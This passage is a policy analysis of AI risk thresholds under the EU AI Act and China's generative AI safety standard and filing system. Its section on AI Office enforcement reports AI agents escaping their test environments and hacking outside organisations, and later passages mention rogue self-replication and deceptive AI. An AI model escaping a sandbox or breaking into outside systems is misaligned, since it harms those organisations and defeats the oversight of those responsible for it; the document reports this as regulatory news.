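Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds, based on whether a model could help someone with some training but no expertise carry out an attack. Neither stated what probability of an attack would be acceptable. xAI's numerical criterion measures how often the model refuses restricted questions, not how much it could help an attacker. A model that knew enough to guide an attack would meet that criterion if it answered 3 percent of those questions. Under the other two frameworks, the model would need safeguards that the company considered sufficient, and a 3 percent answer rate might not be low enough.

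xAI's criterion is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check. It may also offer less protection than it seems to, since an attacker can ask again. If each rewording of a question had a separate 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 would succeed about 64 percent of the time.

OpenAI's fixed comparison date of 2021 prevents it from arguing that a new model adds little to what rival models already offer. If companies compared their models with the best tools available today, they could all make that argument. But OpenAI's framework also allowed it, under several conditions, to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The risk one company accepts can therefore depend partly on what another has done. A signatory that used such a clause would still have to explain to the AI Office why the risk was acceptable.

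Companies have sometimes treated doubt as a reason for caution. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. These choices in effect add a generous safety margin. However, companies often revise their frameworks, so the 2025 criteria may have changed.

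### What the AI Office can demand

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

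The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how evaluations work. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the computers that run it, even beyond the access the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did, so that the provider cannot learn the tests.

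The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging their independence, it considers any contract they had with a provider in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

The company first decides what level of risk is acceptable, but these powers let the Commission examine that decision afterwards and override it. The Commission can require safeguards against a risk that an evaluation has revealed only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act does not set a level of risk for this phrase either, so the Commission would have to decide for itself how much risk is too much.

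It may struggle to do that often. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had supported a proposal for 100. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information or begin an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

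### Has the AI Office questioned any company's criteria?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Henning in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions covered subjects including protection against model theft, outside evaluators' access, how companies respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

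Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

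None of these public accounts mentions risk tiers, safety margins or the level of risk a company accepts. The question about safety recommendations comes closest, because a company that ignored an evaluator's warning would have to explain why. The requests themselves may cover more than the public accounts do. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen has also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. Under the code, however, each company decides what counts as a success.

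The hacking cases may not produce an answer either. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also cites legal experts who question how far the office's powers extend. The exemption would matter less if the model involved was already on the market when the tests took place. Signatories to the code promise to assess risks throughout development and to stop if the risks become unacceptable, but if the lawyers are right, that promise may be hard to enforce until a model reaches the market.

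The AI Office is still better placed than anyone else to question the criteria. Signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks, so it can compare where each company's tiers begin and how large its margins are. It could ask the company with the most lenient threshold for biological weapons to explain the difference, without first deciding on the right threshold.

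## How does China turn its generative AI rules into pass marks?

In China, a national standard sets the pass marks for generative AI, such as a 90 percent qualified rate for output, whereas companies in the EU choose their own risk thresholds. But providers in China write the test questions themselves, so they still have some control over the result.

### From the Cybersecurity Law to a national standard

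China banned certain online content long before it made rules on AI. Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law, as adopted in 2016, forbids people to use the internet to incite subversion or separatism, promote terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spread obscene material. Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures, in the translation on AGORA, applies nearly the same list to generative AI. Article 9 of the Measures makes providers responsible for what their services generate as if they had produced it themselves. A company would therefore have trouble defending itself by saying that a user had asked for the banned text.

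Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property, fair competition and other people's rights, and make generated content more accurate and reliable. Later articles cover matters such as training data, data labelling and complaints. Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment, but the Measures don't specify what the assessors should test.

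The standards committee TC260 wrote the missing tests. It published a draft in October 2023 and a finished technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on November 1 that year.

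| Duty in the Interim Measures | Requirement in the standard | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out banned and discriminatory content (Article 4) | At least 90% of sampled output free of the listed risks | Answers to at least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software |
| Use lawful training data (Article 7) | Licences, contracts or collection records | Samples of each kind, such as 1,000 items the provider collected itself |
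| Have consent or another legal basis for using personal information (Article 7) | The same | At least 4,000 items from all the training data |
| Train data labellers and check their work (Article 8) | Different people label and review | Training records and at least 10 task logs |
| Guard minors against addiction (Article 10) | Guardians can set limits, for example on usage time | The service's interface |
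| Handle complaints promptly (Article 15) | A complaints channel, rules and time limits | Complaint records |

To pass the check on personal information, every sampled item that contains such information must have consent or another legal basis. This pass mark is much stricter than the 90 percent rule, but the check can still miss violations because 4,000 items are a tiny part of a modern training set. If one item in 10,000 had no legal basis, a set of a billion items would contain 100,000 of them, and the assessor would still have about a two-in-three chance of finding none.

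### What "recommended" means

"GB" stands for the Chinese words for "national standard". Standards marked "GB" alone are mandatory, while an added "T" marks a standard as recommended. Companies may choose whether to follow a recommended standard, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (2024). TC260's technical documents are not national standards, but they often serve as guidance until one is ready.

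Companies probably have less choice than the label suggests. The standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, the procedure for registering a public-facing service with the internet regulator. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported in 2024 that providers had to assess their services against these requirements when they filed.

A provider that follows the standard must meet every provision worded with "shall" (应), while "should" (宜) marks a recommendation. In the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), the main text uses "shall" for both the 90 percent rule and the 5 percent limit for data sources. Most of the other numbers are in an appendix of test methods labelled as reference material. A provider could therefore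 measure its 90 percent in another way and still claim to follow the standard, although an assessor might disagree.

### The 31 risks

Another appendix lists the risks in five groups, which match the five duties in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The test methods include a suggested minimum number of questions for each risk and, for some risks, a suggested minimum number of keywords, which software uses to find banned content. The totals for each group roughly indicate the standard's priorities.

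| Group | Risks | Mainly protects | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | The state and public order | 400 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Individuals, as members of a group | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Businesses and owners of intellectual property | 100 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Individuals | 140 | None |
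| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | People who rely on accurate answers | 40 | None |

Three of the eight risks in the "core socialist values" group are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Many other countries ban or restrict some of the other five, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred. "False and harmful information" could mean a fake cancer cure or an unwelcome account of a protest, depending on who applies the term.

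The risks to individuals include discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation or health, and damage to a person's reputation, privacy, or physical or mental health. Most of the commercial risks are to companies, such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

The two reliability risks apply only to services with high safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. One covers answers that grossly contradict scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and the other answers that contain no serious error but don't help the user. If an ordinary chatbot gave the wrong boiling point for alcohol, the mistake probably wouldn't lower its score against the 90 percent pass mark. The main text separately requires every provider to take measures to improve accuracy but sets no minimum level of accuracy.

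CSET, which translated the May 2024 draft, described it as primarily concerned with content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including defamation and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The narrower political risks make up a small part of the list of risks. The emphasis on public order is clearer in the keywords. Of the 2,500 that the standard assigns to particular risks, 1,600 are for the "core socialist values" group and none are for privacy or intellectual property.

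### Checking the training data

To apply the 5 percent limit on illegal or unhealthy content, a provider must check a random sample from each source before collecting data from it, and check again afterwards. Illegal or unhealthy content mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups.

The standard doesn't specify the size of these samples. If a provider checks only 20 pages from a website where 10 percent of the pages are illegal or unhealthy, twice the permitted share, the website has about a 39 percent chance of passing. It passes if the sample contains no more than one bad page, because one in 20 is exactly 5 percent, which is still allowed.

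The result also depends on what counts as a source, which can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. A web forum with 8 percent bad content would fail as a domain. If the same forum made up a tenth of an open-source dataset, and the rest had 1 percent bad content, the whole dataset would pass with 1.7 percent.

The provider must then filter all its training data to remove illegal and unhealthy content. The appendix describes two checks that an assessor runs separately on the filtered text, images, audio and video. In the manual check, people examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, and at least 96 percent must be clean. In the technical check, software examines at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent must be clean.

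The technical check covers far more data, roughly 1.5 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. The standard gives no reason for the higher pass mark, but keyword searches miss harmful text that doesn't contain the keywords, so they will often make a dataset look cleaner than a careful reader would find it.

### Building the test banks

The appendix describes the materials to prepare before testing the model: a keyword library, three question banks, and classification models, which are programs that sort content into categories.

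| Material | Minimum size | Coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | The 17 risks on core socialist values and discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions for testing output | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The same 17 risks as the keyword library | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 13 topics, including China's political system, history, ethnicity, gender and health | Monthly |
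| Classification models | Not stated | All 31 risks | Not stated |

Two question banks can both follow the appendix and still test quite different things, because the minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 1,130 of the 2,000 output questions. The provider can spread the other 870 as it likes, so questions about core socialist values could make up anywhere from 20 to 64 percent of the bank.

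A model may refuse at most 5 percent of the questions it should answer. Without this limit, a model could pass by refusing everything, because a refusal usually contains none of the listed risks and the model could score close to 100 percent on the output test. The questions cover topics that a cautious Chinese company might prefer its model to avoid, including the country's political system and its "heroic martyrs".

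Specialised models get an exception. A cooking assistant, for example, need not answer questions about Chinese history, but its provider must then add such questions to the bank of questions the model should refuse.

The classification models must cover every risk, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for them. A provider could pass the technical check more easily by using a classification model that misses many harmful answers. The manual check limits this problem because the generative model must pass both checks.

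### One question from the bank to the verdict

Suppose a company is assessing a chatbot called Elm, which works in Chinese and English. An employee writes this question for the output bank: "A job applicant has hepatitis B. Write her a rejection letter that gives another reason." The company files it under discrimination based on health, a category that needs at least 50 questions. The bank must cover both of Elm's languages, but the appendix doesn't specify how many questions each language needs.

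The company also needs a written procedure for recognising each risk. It might classify an answer as discriminatory if it helps an employer reject someone because of an infection that doesn't affect the job. Under a narrower rule that covered only openly insulting language, the same answer would count as acceptable.

For the manual check, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random. If the bank holds 2,000, a draw of 1,000 has a 50 percent chance of including the hepatitis question. The technical check uses a draw of the same size. If the assessor makes the two draws separately, the chance that neither includes the question is one in four.

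Suppose the manual check includes this prompt, and Elm writes a polite letter explaining that the company has chosen someone with more experience. Under the broader rule, the assessor marks the answer as a failure. The assessor judges the model's raw output, so a filter that would have blocked the letter before a user saw it doesn't help Elm's score. The technical check could easily miss the problem, because the letter doesn't mention hepatitis or insult anyone.

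Suppose 70 of the 1,000 answers in the manual check contain a listed risk. Elm's qualified rate is then 93 percent, which passes because the minimum is 90 percent. Every failure counts the same, whether the answer helps to hide discrimination, discloses a trade secret or calls for the overthrow of the government. If the software finds a risk in 40 of the 1,000 answers in the technical check, Elm passes that check too, with 96 percent.

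The assessor next draws at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. With 300 from each, Elm must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and at most 15 of those it should answer. Suppose Elm refuses 290 of the first set and 17 of the second, including a harmless question about the Qing dynasty. It fails on the second set, because 17 refusals is 5.7 percent and the limit is 5 percent.

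Elm therefore fails the whole item on output safety, even though it passed both 90 percent checks. To pass an item, a service must achieve every expected result except a few optional ones. For output safety, the expected results also include written company policies, technical measures to improve accuracy, and correct labels on generated images and videos.

Output safety is one of 22 items in the appendix, and an assessor judges each as compliant or non-compliant. The standard has no rule for combining these judgments, so it is unclear from the text whether two extra refusals make Elm fail overall, or whether its company could file anyway and explain the problem.

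Passing the test would not make Elm's 70 bad answers legal. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The 90 percent mark is better understood as a minimum for the model. The standard also requires providers to screen what users type and to employ people who monitor the service.

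### What changed between the versions

The main percentages stayed the same in all four versions, from the October 2023 draft to the final standard. TC260 mostly changed where it put them and how firmly it worded them.

| Rule | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% limit for data sources | Main text | Main text | Main text | Main text |
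| 90% qualified rate for output | Main text | Main text | For reference | Main text |
| 96% and 98% for training data | Main text | Main text | For reference | For reference |
| Refusal limits of 95% and 5% | Main text | Main text | For reference | For reference |
| Sizes of banks and keyword library | Required | Recommended | For reference | For reference |
| List of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Binding appendix | For reference | For reference |
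| Suspending users who enter banned content | No rule | After three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number | Provider sets the number |
| Foundation models not filed with the regulator | Banned | Banned if from a third party | No rule | No rule |

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) stated that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", a requirement no language model could have met. By February 2024, providers only had to take technical measures to reduce errors. The October 2023 draft also advised limiting keywords to 10 Chinese characters or five words in other languages, but the committee dropped this advice in the next version.

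In February 2024, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* made the sizes of the question banks recommendations. The Chinese text uses "shall" for the pass rates and "should" for the sizes, and recommended provisions did not affect the overall result. A provider with only 1,000 output questions could therefore have reported that it fully met the requirements, even though a "random" sample of 1,000 would have included every question in its bank.

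In the May 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China kept the 5 percent limit in the main text but put all the tests of output in an appendix for reference, so a provider could have met every requirement in the main text without reaching any pass mark for what its model generated. The final standard restored the 90 percent rate to the main text but left the test method in the appendix.

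It is unclear why TC260 moved the 90 percent rate out of the main text and then back. In 2024, SESEC reported plans for pilot trials in which companies would assess themselves with help from a technical support group. The trials may have influenced the final text.

The reasons for two other changes are somewhat clearer. According to Geopolitechs, the ban on unfiled foundation models drew strong criticism from Chinese AI companies and experts, and regulators dropped it in response. Under the new draft, a Chinese company could fine-tune an open model such as Meta's Llama 3 and offer it as a service. Geopolitechs also said the vaguer rule on suspending users was meant to give companies more flexibility. Both explanations come from one observer, but the timing of the first change is consistent with the explanation given for it.

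The rules on training data changed in a similar direction. Both early versions barred providers from training on information that the authorities had blocked under China's cybersecurity laws. The October draft cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which allowed the authorities to block banned information from abroad. The last two versions omit the training ban, so a provider can apparently use data from a blocked foreign website if the data passes the other checks.

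In a passage that was later deleted, TC260 told providers in February 2024 to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The passage included no test or pass mark. It is missing from the May draft and the final standard, and the 31 listed risks do not include any of these dangers by name.

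The final version is stricter than the February document in some ways and looser in others. It added regular checks for backdoors, rules for models that run on a user's own device, and detailed methods for checking company records. It also requires the output bank to cover every language the service supports. But it dropped two of the February document's rules. One gave each service an overall verdict of meeting the requirements fully, partially or not at all, depending on how many provisions it satisfied. The other required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house report.

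CSET questions how far the stricter parts of the final text can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and release new models quickly. A full set of manual checks would be a serious burden for a company that updates its model every few weeks. The standard requires a new assessment only after "important" updates, which each company defines in its own management rules.

### What the numbers leave open

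Many requirements still have no numerical threshold. Providers that need foreign training data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A provider that uses no foreign data passes automatically, while one that uses 60 percent has to persuade the assessor that this is reasonable. The October 2023 draft had instead required a reasonable mix from every provider.

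A provider also needs "multiple" sources for each language and type of data, and two would presumably be enough. The number of people monitoring a service must suit its size, and services used for medical information or psychological counselling need protection that suits their risks. An assessor can ask for a policy on each of these points but has no set level to judge it against, much as with the process requirements in Korea and the EU.

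Four of the 31 listed risks are also open-ended categories, such as "other types of discriminatory content". The standard doesn't define a refusal either. If Elm replied, "I can't write that letter, but here is what the law says about hepatitis B", one assessor could count it as a refusal and another as an answer.

The provider's control over the questions probably matters more than any of these gaps. Suppose Elm gives bad answers to 2 percent of straightforward questions and 30 percent of questions written to provoke them. If provocative questions make up a fifth of the bank, Elm's expected qualified rate is 92.4 percent, and it will probably pass. If they make up two-fifths, the rate falls to 86.8 percent, and it will probably fail. The appendix specifies how many questions each risk needs but not how difficult they should be.

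A provider can also prepare its model for the test. The standard's main text suggests building a bank of questions that make the model give risky answers, using the bank to improve the model, and then retesting. This is good engineering, but nothing in the standard stops a company from reusing those questions in the formal assessment. A high score might then show only that the model has learned the answers to those questions.

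There are good reasons to let providers write questions. An image generator needs different questions from a legal chatbot, and a company knows best where its own model tends to go wrong. A single public question bank would also be easy to train on. But a secret bank written by an outside body would avoid that problem and make different companies' scores comparable.

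## Who decides whether a Chinese AI service has passed?

The Cyberspace Administration of China decides whether an AI service may go online, although a Chinese provider can write its own test questions and mark its own answers. Officials read the provider's assessment, try the model themselves and can keep asking for changes. They start from the written pass marks, but it is unclear how closely they keep to them.

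### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires it to file with the regulator as well as undergo a security assessment. The Measures don't define these abilities. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice the filing duty covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators, wherever the developer is based. It doesn't cover tools that a company uses only internally, because Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the mainland public.

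The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for the safety assessment that providers must submit when they file. A company could use another method only if the officials handling its filing accepted it, and the company cannot legally launch without a filing number.

App stores add to the pressure. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps (Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, 2023). Some stores now ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new app.

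The legal basis for holding back a launch is weaker than the practice suggests. Article 17 borrows its filing procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after its service starts. Filing after launch suits a record-keeping duty better than a licence. Regulators kept this procedure, which is largely a formality, and added a much stricter one for generative models. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the stricter procedure's consultations and tests.

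### The filing procedure

An undated guide from the city government of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, divides the stricter procedure into six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notification | Company | Contacts the provincial internet office and gets the filing form |
| 2. Preparation | Company | Prepares documents that address the assessment points |
| 3. Assessment | Company | Assesses the service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts |
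| 4. Submission | Company | Gives the documents and accounts to the provincial office |
| 5. Provincial review | Provincial office | Checks the documents and tests the model, then forwards the case or asks for changes |
| 6. National review | Cyberspace Administration | Reviews the documents and the technology, then issues a filing number or makes the company file again |

The company can carry out the safety assessment itself or hire an outside institution. Along with the assessment report, the company submits its service agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword list and test questions. Officials can therefore see whether the questions are unusually easy, although no published rule sets how hard they should be.

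The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with the filters that screen the service's output and one without. The filtered account shows officials what a user would see. The unfiltered account shows how far the service depends on the filters, since a model that readily produces banned content might look harmless with them on.

Apps that use an already filed model through a programming interface go through a lighter procedure called registration. A local office handles it, and the company doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. Sabio (2026) writes in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company generally needs the full procedure if it fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy of an open one. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes a filed model would probably go through all six steps, while a competitor that only writes prompts for the same model could register.

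Guangzhou's guide may not match practice elsewhere. Sabio, who writes for a company that sells filing services, notes that no public checklist covers every province.

### How many services pass, and how long it takes

The number of generative AI services that had completed filing was 64 at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, it was 1,245, and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

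The regulator doesn't guarantee a processing time. Sabio says full filing can take several months, especially if officials test the model repeatedly. Sabio's employer has some reason to make the process sound difficult, but Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that some companies initially waited several months for approval.

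In September and October 2026, 133 services completed filing, or about three per working day. If officials had repeated the standard's manual check of 1,000 answers for each service, they would have read 133,000 answers in two months. Even with provincial offices sharing the work, officials probably check far fewer answers or rely heavily on software. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

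The public can see which services have passed, but not their scores or how many attempts they needed. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page.

### How much discretion officials have

The best evidence of official testing is the Guangzhou guide, which requires test accounts and describes provincial technical tests. If a model doesn't pass, the company must revise its documents or adjust the model in line with the office's feedback, then resubmit. The guide sets no deadline for a decision and describes no appeal.

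Interviews add detail but are harder to verify. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on conversations between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing. It reports that companies may have to fine-tune a model several times before officials are satisfied, which fits the Guangzhou guide. The lawyers also agreed that officials focus on content control, although none of the actual tests are public.

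Other claims are closer to hearsay. Some of the lawyers said the Cyberspace Administration had outsourced tests to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. According to industry anecdotes, officials sometimes require filing for products meant only for business customers. Sources also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the documents. The guide answers this for Guangdong, the province that includes Guangzhou, but practice may differ elsewhere.

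None of this evidence shows whether officials apply a stricter pass mark than the standard's 90 percent. They could demand changes from a service that meets every written threshold, or overlook a small failure. Elm, the invented chatbot that refused two more harmless questions than the standard allows, might get its filing number anyway, or its company might have to spend another month fine-tuning it.

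Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. For chatbots offered to the public, the evidence supports Sheehan, because officials test the model first and a company needs a filing number to launch. Zhang's description better fits the lighter procedure for apps built on filed models.

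Discretion makes the outcome hard for companies to predict, but it may also have improved the regulator's judgment. Sheehan writes that officials had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022. He argues that years of designing test procedures and reviewing results gave them a much better understanding and made enforcement more reasonable. A regulator that only checked for a score of 90 percent would have learned much less about the models.

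Local governments also have a reason to want applications approved. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. The same government may therefore want both strict control and a growing local industry, though the subsidies don't show that its officials approve weak applications.

### What happens after a failure or a breach

A company that doesn't pass can change its model and try again, which is why one of the lawyers told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail. But a company could spend a long time revising and retrying, and outsiders don't know how many do because the regulator publishes only successful filings.

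Launching without filing is riskier. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration targeted missing filings and registrations in a national campaign against irregularities in AI apps, according to Sabio. Possible consequences include a formal interview with regulators, an order to correct the problem, suspension of the AI function and removal of the app. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that officials are especially likely to take down an unfiled service if it has many users or generates illegal content.

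The same guide describes the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content that the AI generated. A good score on the standard's test would probably not have been a defence, because the case concerned what the service actually produced.

Other enforcement has also focused on particular kinds of content. Late in 2025 the regulator was acting against AI impersonation, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). In February 2026 it cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). It is unclear whether the regulator has ever withdrawn a filing because a service's qualified rate fell below 90 percent.

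Changes to a model after approval may be a bigger gap. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days. Yet the Cyberspace Administration announced only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than a thousand services were on its list. Companies often update their models every few weeks, so most updates evidently don't lead to a published change. Officials may hear about some informally, since Bit Wise describes continuing contact between regulators and providers after launch. But the version people use may differ considerably from the one officials tested.

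### Where severe risks come in

The standard's list of risks doesn't name weapons assistance or loss of human control, so a provider can complete every test without asking about either. A careful provider could include questions about making weapons under the risk of promoting terrorism, but the pass marks would still give little protection.

Suppose Elm's company writes 2,000 output questions, including the suggested minimum of 50 on terrorism, and all 50 ask for help with making weapons. If Elm helps with those 50 and answers the rest safely, its overall qualified rate is 97.5 percent. The company also writes 500 questions that Elm should refuse, including the suggested minimum of 20 on terrorism, and all 20 are about weapons. If Elm answers those 20 and refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 96 percent, just above the required 95. Elm passes both tests despite helping with every weapons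 question.

An official who noticed this could withhold the filing number. The best argument for giving officials discretion is probably that, unlike the standard's percentages, they can treat one kind of failure as much worse than another. But no published rule requires officials to look for the problem.

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals with severe risks more directly. TC260 published the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that the framework names two such risks as key concerns: help with building weapons of mass destruction, and "rogue replication", in which an AI system copies itself outside human control.

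Version 2.0 also sets out five levels of risk, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. This could help regulators decide which systems need the most attention. But the framework is non-binding guidance, and it doesn't specify a test result at which a developer must stop.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on January 1, 2026 added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives companies no new test to pass, but it gives regulators a clearer statutory basis for writing one. Neither the framework nor the amended law sets an acceptable level of risk for weapons assistance or loss of control.

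It is unclear whether TC260 issued a standard in 2026 that tests for these dangers. The plans that Bird & Bird described at the end of 2025 covered AI that imitates human companionship, machines sold with a preinstalled model, and AI chips. The rules on companion services came out in 2026, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Chambers reports that they require a security assessment once a service reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. That user threshold determines which services need an assessment but doesn't limit how much psychological harm they may cause.

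The filing system could cover severe risks without much change. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing requirements for pre-release assessment, monitoring and rapid response to more serious threats. Officials already get access to models, including versions without filters, and can delay a launch. But they would need different expertise, because an official who can recognise banned political content may not know whether an answer would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

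Timing is a harder problem, because filing applies to services offered to the public. A company could use a powerful model internally for months without filing, and in that time someone could steal the model or it could escape the company's control. A test before public release would come too late to prevent either.

The LessWrong post proposes that China require leading developers to publish safety policies, test new models for dangerous capabilities and take planned precautions if they find any. It calls this strategy "well-validated", which seems too strong, since no company's policy has yet had to stop a catastrophe. If China copied the EU's version, each company would choose its own acceptable level of risk. The Cyberspace Administration could reject levels it found too lenient by withholding filing numbers, but it would be setting the acceptable level case by case. Under its current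 practice, it would not have to publish its reasons.

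## Who writes the technical requirements, and with what expertise?

Chinese officials who review a new AI service start from pass marks that AI companies helped write. Companies also play a large part in writing the EU's standards for high-risk systems, although two counts of the standards committee's members differ on whether companies form a majority. In Korea, the science ministry and several public agencies produced the detailed rules and guidance.

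### Two counts of JTC 21's members

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 people involved in JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's standards.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

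Companies and consultancies together made up 55 percent of participants. The European Commission broadly agreed, acknowledging in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

In March 2025, a JTC 21 group working on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and interests. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman that, according to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission gave no percentages or response rate.

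The two counts could differ even if the membership had not changed. Corporate Europe Observatory found most of its 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21, and added others from conference profiles and fellow members' posts. The Commission said the full list had more than 200 names. If there were exactly 200, the group missed 57, and companies and consultancies could have supplied from 39 to 68 percent of the members. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. That seems optimistic, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win clients by advertising their role.

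A different weakness of questionnaires is that some people don't answer them. Suppose the committee had 110 experts from industry and 90 others. If 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second replied, the second group would make up 55 percent of the answers but only 45 percent of the committee. People who care about inclusiveness may well be more likely to answer questions about it.

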